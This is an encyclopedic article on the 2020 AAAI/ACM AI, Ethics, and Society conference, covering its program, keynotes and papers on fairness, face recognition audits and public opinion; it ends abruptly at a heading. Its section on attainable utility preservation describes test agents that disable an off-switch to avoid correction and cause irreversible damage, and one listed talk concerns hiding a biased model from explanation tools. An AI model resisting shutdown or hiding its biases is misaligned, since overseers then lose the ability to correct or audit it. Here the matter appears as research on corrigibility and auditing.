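# AIES 2020: the third AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society

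## The organizers, the program, the keynotes and the awards

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is an annual academic conference on the moral, legal and social consequences of artificial intelligence. Two scholarly societies founded it in 2018: the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), for AI researchers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers computing as a whole. The third edition, AIES 2020, took place in New York on 7 and 8 February 2020. Its *Call for Papers* lists the venue as the Hilton New York Midtown. The conference coincided with the start of AAAI-20, a much larger technical conference in the same city. AAAI listed AIES on its program alongside tutorials and workshops, and AAAI-20's main technical sessions began on 9 February.

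AIES 2020 met in person before the pandemic disrupted other conferences that year. ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGAI, sponsored it along with several other meetings. Because of the pandemic, one of those meetings was cancelled at the last minute and another moved online, according to SIGAI's annual report in *Volume 6, Issue 2* (2020) of its newsletter, AI Matters. The AIES series has continued, and AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AIES2025 best paper award winners!* (2025) reported on the eighth edition, held in Madrid in October 2025.

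*Student Program for the 1st Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* records the founders' reasons for starting AIES. The organizers wrote that AI was spreading through daily life and that people now commonly discussed topics such as value alignment, data handling and bias, regulation, and the displacement of workers. They thought no single discipline could deal with these topics, and AAAI and ACM wanted to address them "in a scientific context". The emphasis had shifted two years later, when the 2020 chairs mentioned "AI-hype" in the first line of their call and opened with privacy, surveillance, inequality, power relations, accountability and sanctions, among other topics. Value alignment now appeared further down, in the list of welcome topics. The chairs also wanted to hear from people with "lived experience" of AI's effects as well as from academics.

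Three terms recur throughout the program. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior accord with human values. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, norms and company commitments that shape how people build and use AI. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups, often by comparing rates of success or error between them. Many of the speakers addressed the conflict between different measures of fairness. For example, a bank might try to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or the same share of those in each group who would repay. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a bank that approves exactly those who would repay meets the second standard but fails the first.

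### Who ran it, and on what rules

Four program co-chairs organized the conference and edited its proceedings: Annette Markham (Aarhus University and Loyola University), Julia Powles (University of Western Australia), Toby Walsh (University of New South Wales, the research agency Data61 and TU Berlin) and Anne L. Washington (New York University). They worked under a committee of seven, which AIES's *Steering Committee* lists as Vincent Conitzer (Duke University), Gillian Hadfield (University of Toronto), Subbarao Kambhampati (Arizona State University and AAAI), Sven Koenig (University of Southern California and ACM SIGAI), Francesca Rossi (IBM), Bobby Schnabel (University of Colorado Boulder) and Shannon Vallor (Santa Clara University).

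A separate program for students had three chairs, according to AIES's *Student Track Organizing Committee*: Kishonna L. Gray of the University of Illinois at Chicago, Vandana Janeja of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and Josephine Namayanja of the University of Massachusetts Boston. Students applied with sole-authored work and a letter of support from their advisor. The chairs preferred applicants who had settled on a topic but still had substantial work ahead, according to AIES's *Submission information (students)*, presumably because advice is most useful at that stage.

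Papers could run to six pages, plus a seventh for references, and were due on 4 November 2019. Authors could attach appendices of any length, but reviewers did not have to read them, so authors had to make their case in the paper itself. Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Authors did have to state their primary discipline on the first page, which is unusual for an anonymous manuscript. It makes sense for a conference that invited ethnography, philosophy, case studies, discourse analysis and "aesthetic" approaches alongside experiments. A reviewer trained in machine learning who is given an interview study needs to know which standards its authors were trying to meet. The chairs sent out their decisions on 4 December.

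Under the rule that most affects readers of the proceedings today, an accepted paper could appear as only a one-page abstract, with a link to the full text that had to work for at least two years. The chairs allowed this because some journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. A conference paper counts as a finished publication in computer science, but many other fields count the journal article instead. Authors who had already published their results elsewhere had to use the abstract option. All authors still had to submit a full-length paper, so reviewers judged every submission on the same basis.

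The page numbers in *AIES 2020*, the conference's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, indicate roughly how many authors took the offer. Eleven of the 71 papers, seven talks and four posters, occupy a single page, so the proceedings contain only a summary of each. Not all are from the humanities and social sciences. They include Rida Qadri's study of motorbike-taxi drivers in Jakarta, an ethical critique of fairness methods in healthcare, an algorithm for assigning ride requests to drivers, and a survey about whether lay people understand a mathematical definition of fairness. Some titles also changed between acceptance and print. A talk listed on the schedule as *Nothing to See Here* appears in the proceedings as *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

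The chairs also offered to have a selection of the accepted papers considered for publication in a special track on AI and society at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

### The program

AIES 2020 received 211 submissions and accepted 34 as talks and 37 as posters, according to the chairs' preface to the proceedings. AIES's *Accepted papers* lists the same number of each. The acceptance rate was about 34 percent, down from 38 percent at the first edition in 2018, which accepted 61 of 162 submissions.

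AIES 2020 ran as a single track, so attendees could hear every talk. The Friday session times listed on EasyChair, the conference-management service, allowed fifteen minutes per talk, and the Saturday sessions kept the same pace. Three "spotlight" slots over coffee gave poster authors about two minutes each to advertise their work.

| Day | Session | Talks | Subject of one of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
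| Friday | Fairness 1 | 4 | Moral principles behind rival measures of fairness |
| Friday | Fairness 2 | 4 | Trade-offs in drawing electoral districts |
| Friday | Explanation | 5 | Hiding a biased model from tools meant to expose it |
| Friday | Ethics Under the Surface | 3 | Moral uncertainty in machines that choose policies |
| Friday | Future of Work | 3 | Solidarity among platform drivers in Jakarta |
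| Saturday | Fairness and Value Alignment | 5 | Learning social norms from a children's comic strip |
| Saturday | Policy and Governance | 4 | American public opinion on governing AI |
| Saturday | AI Past and Future | 6 | Whether publishing AI research helps those who misuse it |

Fairness was by far the largest subject. Thirteen of the 34 talks were in sessions with "fairness" in the title, and three of the five talks on explanation also dealt with biased models or definitions of fairness. The subject was also common among the posters. In the last spotlight slot on Saturday afternoon, eight of the twelve were about fair decisions, with topics including how to assign judges to cases and how to repair skewed training data.

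Judging by the abstracts on EasyChair, only one of the five talks in the Saturday session with value alignment in its title was explicitly about that subject, the one on the comic strip. It used a stricter definition than usual, under which an aligned agent *can only* pursue goals and activities that benefit humans. A second talk, on social contracts for selfish AI agents, came close to the subject. The other three were about fairness, face recognition audits and the use of court data to predict the effect of a new policy. More of the alignment work was among the posters, including a method for keeping an agent with a badly specified goal from doing irreversible damage.

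Governance had a larger place in the program than a count of session titles would show. Besides the four talks under "Policy and Governance", the closing session on "AI Past and Future" had one on political activism by AI researchers and another on the risks of open publication. The posters included a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, and a historical study of whether the world needs a central organization for AI. The closing session was the longest of the conference, and its speakers dealt most directly with the division between near-term problems, those of present systems, and long-term problems, those of much more capable future systems, though one pair of speakers thought the division itself had become a nuisance.

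The chairs were evidently pleased with the mix of disciplines. Markham, Powles and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings Abstract*, noted submissions from computer science, philosophy, economics, sociology, psychology and law. The Friday program was similarly varied, with an hour of mathematical work on allocation a few hours before a talk on rhetoric and another on the streets of Jakarta.

### The keynotes

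Five invited speakers had longer slots, and AIES posted abstracts of their planned talks. The talks leaned further toward politics than the papers did. All five abstracts deal with who holds power and how AI shifts it. None is about the technical side of fairness, and none mentions advanced future AI or the alignment problem.

Charlton McIlwain, a professor of media, culture and communication at New York University, spoke first, on the evening before the main conference. The lecture was free and open to the public, and took place at a cinema on the university's campus. It covered the same subject as *Black Software*, his new book about the internet and racial justice. He argued that civil rights activists in the 1960s had tried to warn the country about computing, but the engineers who built the first "thinking" and "learning" machines ignored them and allied themselves with industry, government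 and elite institutions. In his account, these groups together turned the people fighting for racial justice into the problem that the new machines would solve, and the results persist in automated systems today. The lecture's title, *Computerize the Race Problem?*, is the question he thought activists would have asked the country if they had been allowed to frame the agenda.

McIlwain made a strong claim about intent when he wrote that the technologists and their patrons "conspired", but the practical conclusion requires only that the people on whom institutions used these machines had no say in what the machines were for. If that is right, a later check for bias can't fix the main flaw, because someone has already decided which problem to solve and whose behavior counts as the problem. McIlwain wanted the people affected to be in the classrooms, laboratories, boardrooms and government task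 forces where such decisions are made, and above all to have a voice in how the tools are deployed.

Anita Gurumurthy directs IT for Change, a non-governmental organization that works on digital technology and social justice. Gurumurthy spoke about AI and development from the perspective of the global South, the poorer countries that are mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The abstract focuses on corporations and their demand for data. It describes trade deals that liberalize the flow of data across borders, tighten the protection of trade secrets and restrict access to innovations in AI. A government that has signed such a deal will find it hard to keep its citizens' data at home for a local industry to use, and hard to inspect the systems that foreign firms sell to it. Gurumurthy argued that large technology companies and their political backers have in this way taken economic and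 political autonomy away from Southern states.

That is a sweeping claim, and the abstract names no particular treaty or country. A skeptic could answer that poorer states also gain from open data flows and cheap foreign services, which the abstract does not consider. But it does identify a gap in most proposals for AI ethics, since a code of conduct for designers has no bearing on a trade agreement. Gurumurthy concluded that anyone setting norms for AI has to treat the economics of data and the politics of development as one subject that includes data ownership and economic democracy. Amba Kak's poster at the same conference covered the official policies through which India and a United Nations trade body have tried to improve the position of poorer countries.

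Peter Dabrock, a theologian who chaired the German Ethics Council, also used the phrase "data sovereignty", but he meant the sovereignty of the individual, not the state. European data protection had long rested on three principles: people must give informed consent, whoever collects data may use them only for a stated purpose, and nobody should collect more than necessary. Dabrock argued that these principles can no longer protect a person's right to decide about their own information. Much of the value of machine learning comes from uses that nobody had in mind when the data were gathered, so consent to a stated purpose either blocks the new use or becomes so broad that it is meaningless.

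In place of the old principles, Dabrock took up a proposal from the Ethics Council that people should have *controllability* over the use of their data throughout its processing. He stressed that he did not mean control. The difference seems to be roughly that control means approving every step, while controllability means being able to follow what happens and intervene. Dabrock tied this to two further principles, explainability and enforceability. Controllability depends on both, since nobody can intervene in a process that they cannot understand or have no legal power to stop. He also wanted all this without hindering innovation or social cohesion. That may not be possible, because a right to intervene late in the process costs a company a good deal if the data have already gone into a trained model.

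Gina Neff, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticized AI ethics researchers for talking mostly to designers. They ask how to make a tool fairer, more accessible or more accountable, and assume that a well-designed tool will do good unless a bad user spoils it. Neff thought this covers a small part of the problem. In a hypothetical case, a scheduling program could pass every fairness test and still do harm in a firm where managers use it to keep staff permanently on call, and no change to the algorithm would fix that.

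Neff proposed borrowing tools from feminist theory, organization studies and the social study of science and technology. One is the idea of "imagined affordances", the things people believe a technology allows them to do, which shape how they use it whether or not they are right. The other is attention to institutions, because a hospital and a police force will use the same software differently. Neff's criticism applies to a fair part of the program, such as the algorithms for lending, ride-hailing and clustering, but not to all of it. Gunay Kazimzade and Milagros Miceli had spent weeks inside companies that label images for machine learning, and Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued in their talk that fairness metrics can mislead when they ignore how an injustice came about.

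Frank Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland and author of *The Black Box Society*, divided research and activism on algorithmic accountability into two waves. The first tries to correct existing systems. Researchers had shown that technology companies displayed advertisements for lower-paying jobs to women, discriminated against older people and used deceptive designs to push customers into purchases. Lawmakers were starting to respond with bills on transparency and auditing. The legal target is often disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The second wave addresses what Pasquale called "more structural concerns".

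The abstract gives less detail on that second wave than on the first, but the talk's title, *Machines Judging Humans*, indicates one of its concerns. Before a machine can judge a job applicant or a borrower, someone has to turn the judgment into explicit criteria. The promise is that others can inspect and challenge a written criterion, which they cannot do with a manager's hunch. The peril, presumably, is that whatever is hard to state formally gets left out, and that the score comes to stand for the person. Pasquale held that both waves are essential. He was more generous than Neff toward the people who build fairness tools, though the two agree that such tools are not enough.

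The organizers also addressed the theme of power in a free public evening at New York University. The program, given in AIES's *Navigating Surveillant Lands*, consisted of spoken-word poetry, a discussion of policing and occupation from Chicago and New York to Kashmir, and a dance performance with projected images. The performers included poets from a long-term care facility on Roosevelt Island and from a writing workshop run by the Fortune Society, which helps people returning from prison.

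### The awards

No official list of AIES 2020 prizewinners has turned up. The archived conference home page, *Third AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society*, doesn't link to one, and neither AI Matters' *Volume 6, Issue 1* (2020) nor the newsletter's September issue includes one. The chairs may have given no prizes that year, or they may never have posted the winners.

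Awards from AIES 2018, AIES 2019 and AAAI-20 are easy to mistake for AIES 2020 awards. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that *An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks* won best paper at the first AIES, in 2018. For 2019, AIES's *Awards* lists Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer for best paper, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini for best student paper. Raji and Buolamwini also had a new paper on auditing face recognition at AIES 2020, which may add to the confusion. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI20 outstanding paper award winners* (2020) reports that the host conference, AAAI-20, gave its main prize to *WinoGrande*, a test of common-sense reasoning for machines, on 11 February, three days after AIES closed.

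## Algorithms and experiments on alignment, fairness and face recognition

### Keeping an agent's mistakes reversible

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn the highest score it can. Its designers write the reward function, the rule that produces the score, and can easily leave out something important. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function is flawed. The designers can correct the function the next day, but the equipment stays broken. The paper was presented as a poster at AIES 2020 under the longer title *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

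The authors treated reward design as a game of many rounds, in which designers propose a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct the function. If a robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose one round, but if it wrecks a machine, the correct goal may be out of reach in every later round. The designers can't tell the agent to protect the correct goal, since they don't yet know how to write it down. But serious damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, is bad for any goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one.

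Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. It subtracts a penalty from the main reward when an action changes how well the agent could do on them:

Adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

Here s is the agent's situation, a is a possible action and ∅ is doing nothing. R is the main reward as the designers wrote it. Q₁ is the attainable utility of the first auxiliary goal, the total score the agent could collect if it took the action and then pursued only that goal, with distant rewards counting for slightly less. Each pair of bars gives the size of the difference in attainable utility between acting and doing nothing, whether it is a gain or a loss. Dividing by Scale turns the sum into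 a fraction of what the agent could otherwise attain, so the arbitrary units of the auxiliary scores cancel. The designers choose λ, which sets the severity of the penalty, and if it is zero the agent pursues only the main reward, as an ordinary agent would.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in its path. Going straight through the vase earns a main reward of 1.0, and the longer route around it earns 0.9. The robot has three auxiliary goals, and for simplicity each route counts as one action. All the numbers are invented except λ = 0.67, the paper's default.

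| Action | Attainable on goals 1, 2, 3 | Total change | Main reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 8, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 4, 8, 3 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Go round it | 9.8, 7.9, 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

Scale is 24, so the penalty is 0.67 × 9/24, or about 0.25, for breaking the vase and about 0.01 for going round. The robot goes round, although nobody told it that vases matter. With λ at 0.2, the scores would be about 0.93 for breaking the vase and 0.90 for going round, so the robot would break it.

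Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains in ability as well as losses so that an agent has less reason to resist being shut down. An agent that has been switched off cannot pursue any goal, so disabling the switch leaves it far more able to pursue goals than doing nothing would. If only losses were penalized, it could resist correction without penalty. The penalty also depends on what each action is compared with. Comparing it with the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop changes that were happening anyway. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted gives a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt a reason to put the vase back afterwards, because in that world the vase breaks. AUP instead compares acting with doing nothing from the current state at each step.

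Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, tiny worlds made of squares, each designed to expose one kind of misbehavior. They compared it with an ordinary learning agent and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

| Test | Behavior to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
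| Options | Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

When the authors changed AUP's design choices one at a time, every variant failed at least one test. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices, so the results are better evidence for those choices than for attainable utility itself. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate test, though the agents normally had 30. This suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is closely tied to the ability to pursue others.

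The attainable utility preservation (AUP) agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because the effect of disabling the switch came too late for a one-step comparison to detect. When λ, the weight of the penalty for side effects, was set above 1, the agent did not reach its goal. The method also needs a harmless way of doing nothing, which a car on a motorway, for example, doesn't have.

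The next problem was scaling AUP to larger environments. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a game in which an agent can set off spreading disturbances among patterns of living cells. They thought AUP needed more research before it could be used in such large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried it in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a single auxiliary reward that a neural network derived from random exploration. In the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward that the same learning algorithm earned without a penalty, and caused 39% of the side effects. Results on the three static tasks were mixed. In one, AUP cut side effects to 28% and slightly improved the reward. In another, it cut them by only a quarter, and in the third, it cut them to 63% but earned less reward. In those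 last two tasks, a crude penalty on any change to the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward.

Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the reverse of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why. The missing explanation matters because the original argument was that preserving many goals protects the unknown goal.

Later work has used the idea more than the original algorithm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of it in a theoretical design for agents that accept correction. Overman and Bayati adapted it for overseeing language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They objected that the original algorithm required a lot of computation for every auxiliary goal, had no principled way to set λ, and gave no guarantee about how often harm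 would occur.

### Norms from a comic strip

AUP makes an agent cautious without teaching it anything about what people consider acceptable. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) wanted to give an agent a prior, a built-in leaning toward acceptable behavior, before it learned a particular task. Agents usually inferred values by watching people, but demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, and it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something.

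They took their training data from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the behavior is already labeled. The authors collected 1,387 sentences from strips published from 1995 to 2017 and replaced the two names with pronouns so that the names would not give away the labels. They trained classifiers on half of the sentences to sort behavior into normative (following social norms) and non-normative, and tested them on the other half.

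Two of the four classifiers were older kinds of neural network, which reached 69% and 75% accuracy. The other two, BERT and XLNet, were language models already trained on large amounts of general text. They scored about 61% before training on the comic. Afterwards XLNet reached 85% and BERT 91%, above the 82% scored by twenty human participants. The correct answers were those the comic's writers had intended, and BERT had trained on hundreds of their examples, so its higher score doesn't show that it judges manners better than people do.

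A classifier must work outside the comic to act as a prior. The authors tested theirs on plot summaries of science fiction and on plot points from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, after removing its racist and misogynist entries. Five paid workers labeled each sentence, and the authors kept *Plotto* sentences on which at least four agreed and science fiction sentences on which all five agreed. With no further training, BERT scored 74% on *Plotto* and 65% on science fiction, while XLNet scored 54% on *Plotto* and 73% on science fiction.

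The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that about three quarters of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have matched BERT's 74% accuracy. BERT had learned something, since its answers correlated with the workers' labels, but the evidence for transfer without retraining is weak on *Plotto* and moderate on science fiction. A little training on the new material raised BERT's accuracy substantially, to 84% and 87%.

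The classifiers classified each sentence without the preceding context, and their norms came from one American magazine. Frazier and colleagues acknowledged both limits, and also that anyone could swap the labels and train an agent to misbehave. A follow-up, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), used the classifier as they had planned, to shape the behavior of agents with tasks to complete. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) also used the comic.

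Language models have since made a separate norm classifier much less necessary. In 2019, the closest work Frazier and colleagues could cite was an experiment that trained the language model GPT-2 on people's preferences between texts. Developers later made that kind of training standard. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, can also use written principles in place of some of the human judgment. A general model can now assess a whole situation in context without special training on children's comics. The question of whose values it reflects now concerns the people who rate answers and write principles, rather than the editors of *Highlights*. A model that correctly labels an act as wrong may still do it, and no test of classification accuracy can rule that out.

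### Face recognition and the ethics of auditing it

Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, asked whether a face recognition system is better at finding people whose photographs are in its training data. They audited ArcFace, a leading open-source system, using a version trained on about 5.2 million photographs of 93,431 people. The photographs came from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection Microsoft gathered from the internet and withdrew in June 2019.

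Dulhanty and Wong picked 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not, with equal numbers of men and women and 50 photographs of each person. In each trial they hid one photograph among 1,027,058 distractor images and used another photograph of the same person to search for it. ArcFace ranked the right image first in 79.71% of trials for people in the training data and in 75.73% for people outside it. The gap was nearly seven percentage points for women and just over one for men. Dulhanty and Wong suspected that the training data contained too few women for the system to generalize well to women it had not seen. They could not examine the effect of skin type because they had no labels for it.

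Some of the gap could come from differences between the people in the two groups. Those in both collections may be more famous, for example. Training the same model twice, with and without the same individuals, would show whether this matters. The authors took the gap as an argument about consent, since the people in the seven major public training sets they listed had not been asked for permission. The lower figure is arguably more worrying, because a person who had stayed out of the training data would still have come up first about three times in four. A right to refuse inclusion would therefore give little protection against identification.

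In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) described five ethical problems that audits like this one raise. They built CelebSET, a test set of 80 celebrities with equal numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women, and used it to audit commercial systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai.

Their first concern was the narrow scope of an audit. Earlier audits had publicly criticized Microsoft and Amazon for errors in classifying gender, and on that task the gap between their best-served and worst-served groups was now half a percentage point or less. Clarifai, which those audits had not included, had a gap of 19 points. But on age estimation, which the earlier audits had not tested, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points. The companies seem to have fixed the errors that outsiders had measured. Accurate gender classification may also be a poor goal, since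 it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended.

A second concern was that accuracy figures provide little information about how a company built its product. Of the celebrities whom Clarifai's system could name and whose ethnicity the authors could trace, nearly three quarters were white. Testing the system's accuracy on CelebSET would not have exposed this choice of celebrities.

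The remaining three concerns are conflicts between things an auditor has reason to want:

- **Privacy and representation.** A balanced test set needs more faces from groups with few photographs in the source, so each photograph from those groups is likelier to end up in it. For CelebSET the risk was twice as high for Black celebrities as for white ones.
- **Intersectionality and group measures.** Auditors want to capture how several kinds of disadvantage combine in one life, but to compute a gap they have to put each person in a box. CelebSET was balanced by gender and skin type but not by age. Its lighter-skinned women were 32 on average and its darker-skinned men 41, so an apparent racial gap could partly be a gap in age.
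- **Transparency and overexposure.** Publishing the test and naming the companies adds pressure, but companies can then train on the test images or make their systems harder to audit. After earlier audits, IBM withdrew its face recognition from a public service and another firm, Kairos, put its own behind an expensive paywall.

To study the effects of collecting faces without consent, Dulhanty and Wong used a copy of a collection that was itself assembled without consent, arguing that only a realistic system would give relevant results. Raji and colleagues concluded that a bad audit result can justify stopping a deployment, but a good one can't justify going ahead. Explanations of models don't easily solve this problem, because other papers at the conference found that they could mislead users.

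### What a fairness measure can settle

Schutzman (2020), in *Trade-Offs in Fair Redistricting*, examined two ideas of fairness in drawing American electoral districts. The first is a neutral procedure, such as making districts as compact as possible without looking at how people vote, and the second is a fair result. Schutzman measured compactness as 4π times a district's area divided by the square of its perimeter, which gives 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square and close to 0 for a district with long tendrils. Schutzman measured the fairness of the result by partisan symmetry, on which a map scores 1 if either party would win the same number of seats with a given share of the vote, for example eight seats with 55%.

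There are too many possible maps to check them all, so Schutzman used an algorithm that starts from a random map and makes small random changes, looking for improvements on either measure. He ran it from many starting points and, from the resulting sample, kept the maps that no other map beat on both measures.

In North Carolina the most compact maps also had a symmetry score of about 0.99, so the state could have both kinds of fairness with almost no trade-off. In Pennsylvania the most compact maps scored only about 0.92, close to the 0.9 of real maps that courts had found to be extreme Republican gerrymanders. This tilt can arise without intent because Pennsylvania's Democrats are concentrated in cities in the corners of the state, and compact districts use up their votes in a few lopsided wins. A symmetric map there needs contorted districts that reach into Philadelphia and Pittsburgh.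 North Carolina's cities are smaller and more central, so compact districts can mix urban and rural voters.

Schutzman used one Senate election per state and did not account for communities that might want to stay together in one district. In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2019) found paradoxes when they applied symmetry scores like Schutzman's to recent votes in three states, including North Carolina, so a high score there is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. *Fairmandering* (2021) instead questions compactness and argues that mapmakers should optimize for fairness directly.

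In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton challenged the practice of optimizing for a measure of fairness. Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which judges the real world by how far it falls short of a perfectly just one, from non-ideal theory, which starts from actual injustices and asks what causes them and who should act. Fazelpour and Lipton argued that most work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. A researcher imagines a fair world in which some rate is equal across groups, measures the gap, and adjusts the algorithm to close it.

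They saw several problems with this. A comparison between groups can miss injustice that doesn't depend on how other groups are treated. For example, a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts, treats all groups equally but unjustly. The same gap can also have different causes that call for different responses, and the metric does not distinguish between them. Closing a gap without knowing its cause can make matters worse. Nor does a metric settle who is responsible, for instance whether an employer should make up for what schools did earlier.

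Their main example of a harmful fix is graduate admissions in computer science, where an algorithm may not use gender but must admit men and women at equal rates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70 of 100 women apply in human-computer interaction and 30 in machine learning, and that the numbers are reversed for 100 men. At first the program admits 20% of applicants in human-computer interaction and 40% in machine learning, which gives 26 women and 34 men. An algorithm that uses only the applicant's field can equalize those totals only by admitting the same share in both fields. With 60 places that share is 30%, so the program now admits 30 women and 30 men. But the number of women admitted in machine learning, where they are scarcest, drops from 12 to 9, while men gain three places in human-computer interaction. The program now satisfies the fairness metric, but future female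 applicants have a new reason to avoid machine learning.

The example supports the argument, but the rule against looking at gender caused much of the harm. An algorithm allowed to use gender could have admitted more women in machine learning directly. Detecting the harm also required a fairness metric, the admission rate of women within each field. A defender of metrics could also argue that institutions have to make decisions now, while a full causal account of an injustice may take years and remain disputed. Measuring a gap takes little effort, and outsiders can repeat the measurement. Fazelpour and Lipton accepted that metrics help find disparities that deserve investigation. They objected to companies that pass one test and then advertise their product as free of bias.

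*Saving Face* found that Microsoft and Amazon had very small accuracy gaps between demographic groups on the task for which auditors had publicly criticized them. This is good evidence that a simple metric can push a company to act. But the companies' age estimates were still far less accurate for darker-skinned women.

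## Surveys, interviews and role-play on how AI is understood and governed

### What Americans worried about and whom they trusted

Public criticism like that of Microsoft and Amazon has little force unless people care about the problem. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) measured how much Americans cared. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults online in June 2018, and matched and weighted the sample to resemble the adult population. Each respondent saw five of 13 "governance challenges", picked at random, then estimated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully.

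Respondents thought all of it was important. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 means "somewhat important", the 13 averages ran only from 2.47 to 2.62, according to the survey's online *Appendix C*. The estimates of likelihood varied more. Nine of the challenges are shown here:

| Challenge | Average likelihood in the U.S. | Average importance (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 2.53 |
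| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 2.59 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 |
| Hiring bias | 60% | 2.54 |
| Criminal justice bias | 56% | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 |

The four likeliest problems were also the ones in the news at the time. Bias, the largest subject at AIES 2020, came further down.

The last row is odd because the question described accidents that might kill a tenth or more of humanity, yet people rated this as less important than value alignment, for which the example was a machine physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents gave less weight to improbable events. But respondents put the likelihood of critical failures at 55% on average, only five points lower than for value alignment, and that difference is too small to offset the much greater harm. More probably, people were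 rating system failures in general, or chose the middle of the scale because they had no idea, so the 55% figure is a poor guide to how likely Americans thought a catastrophe was.

Each person rated their trust in five of 15 organizations. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% had as much in the U.S. military. No organization reached 50% for managing AI; technology companies got 41% and the federal government 26%. Facebook did worst on both questions. The survey came soon after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, but Facebook had also scored badly in a pilot survey a year earlier. AAAI, one of the two societies behind AIES, scored about the same as technology companies, though roughly one person in five had no opinion on little-known organizations like it.

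Studies of genetically modified food had found that people who distrust the institutions behind a technology tend to oppose it. Zhang and Dafoe found no such link for AI, in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In that survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). At most 33% therefore had more confidence in government and 41% in companies, which is close to the 2018 results and in the same order. However, the wording differs too much to show a trend. Zhang and Dafoe asked about managing AI "in the best interests of the public", which is partly a question about motives. Pew asked whether the government could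 regulate AI *effectively* and whether U.S. companies, a broader group than technology companies, would develop and use it responsibly (chart in Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

People still want the government to act on AI, despite distrusting it. In 2018, 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, though that is an easy statement to agree with. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Young people's views may have changed most. In 2018, only 40% of people under 38 rated the challenges "very important", compared with 85% of those aged 73 and over. Gallup (2026) asked a different question and found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

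### Two ways of defining AI

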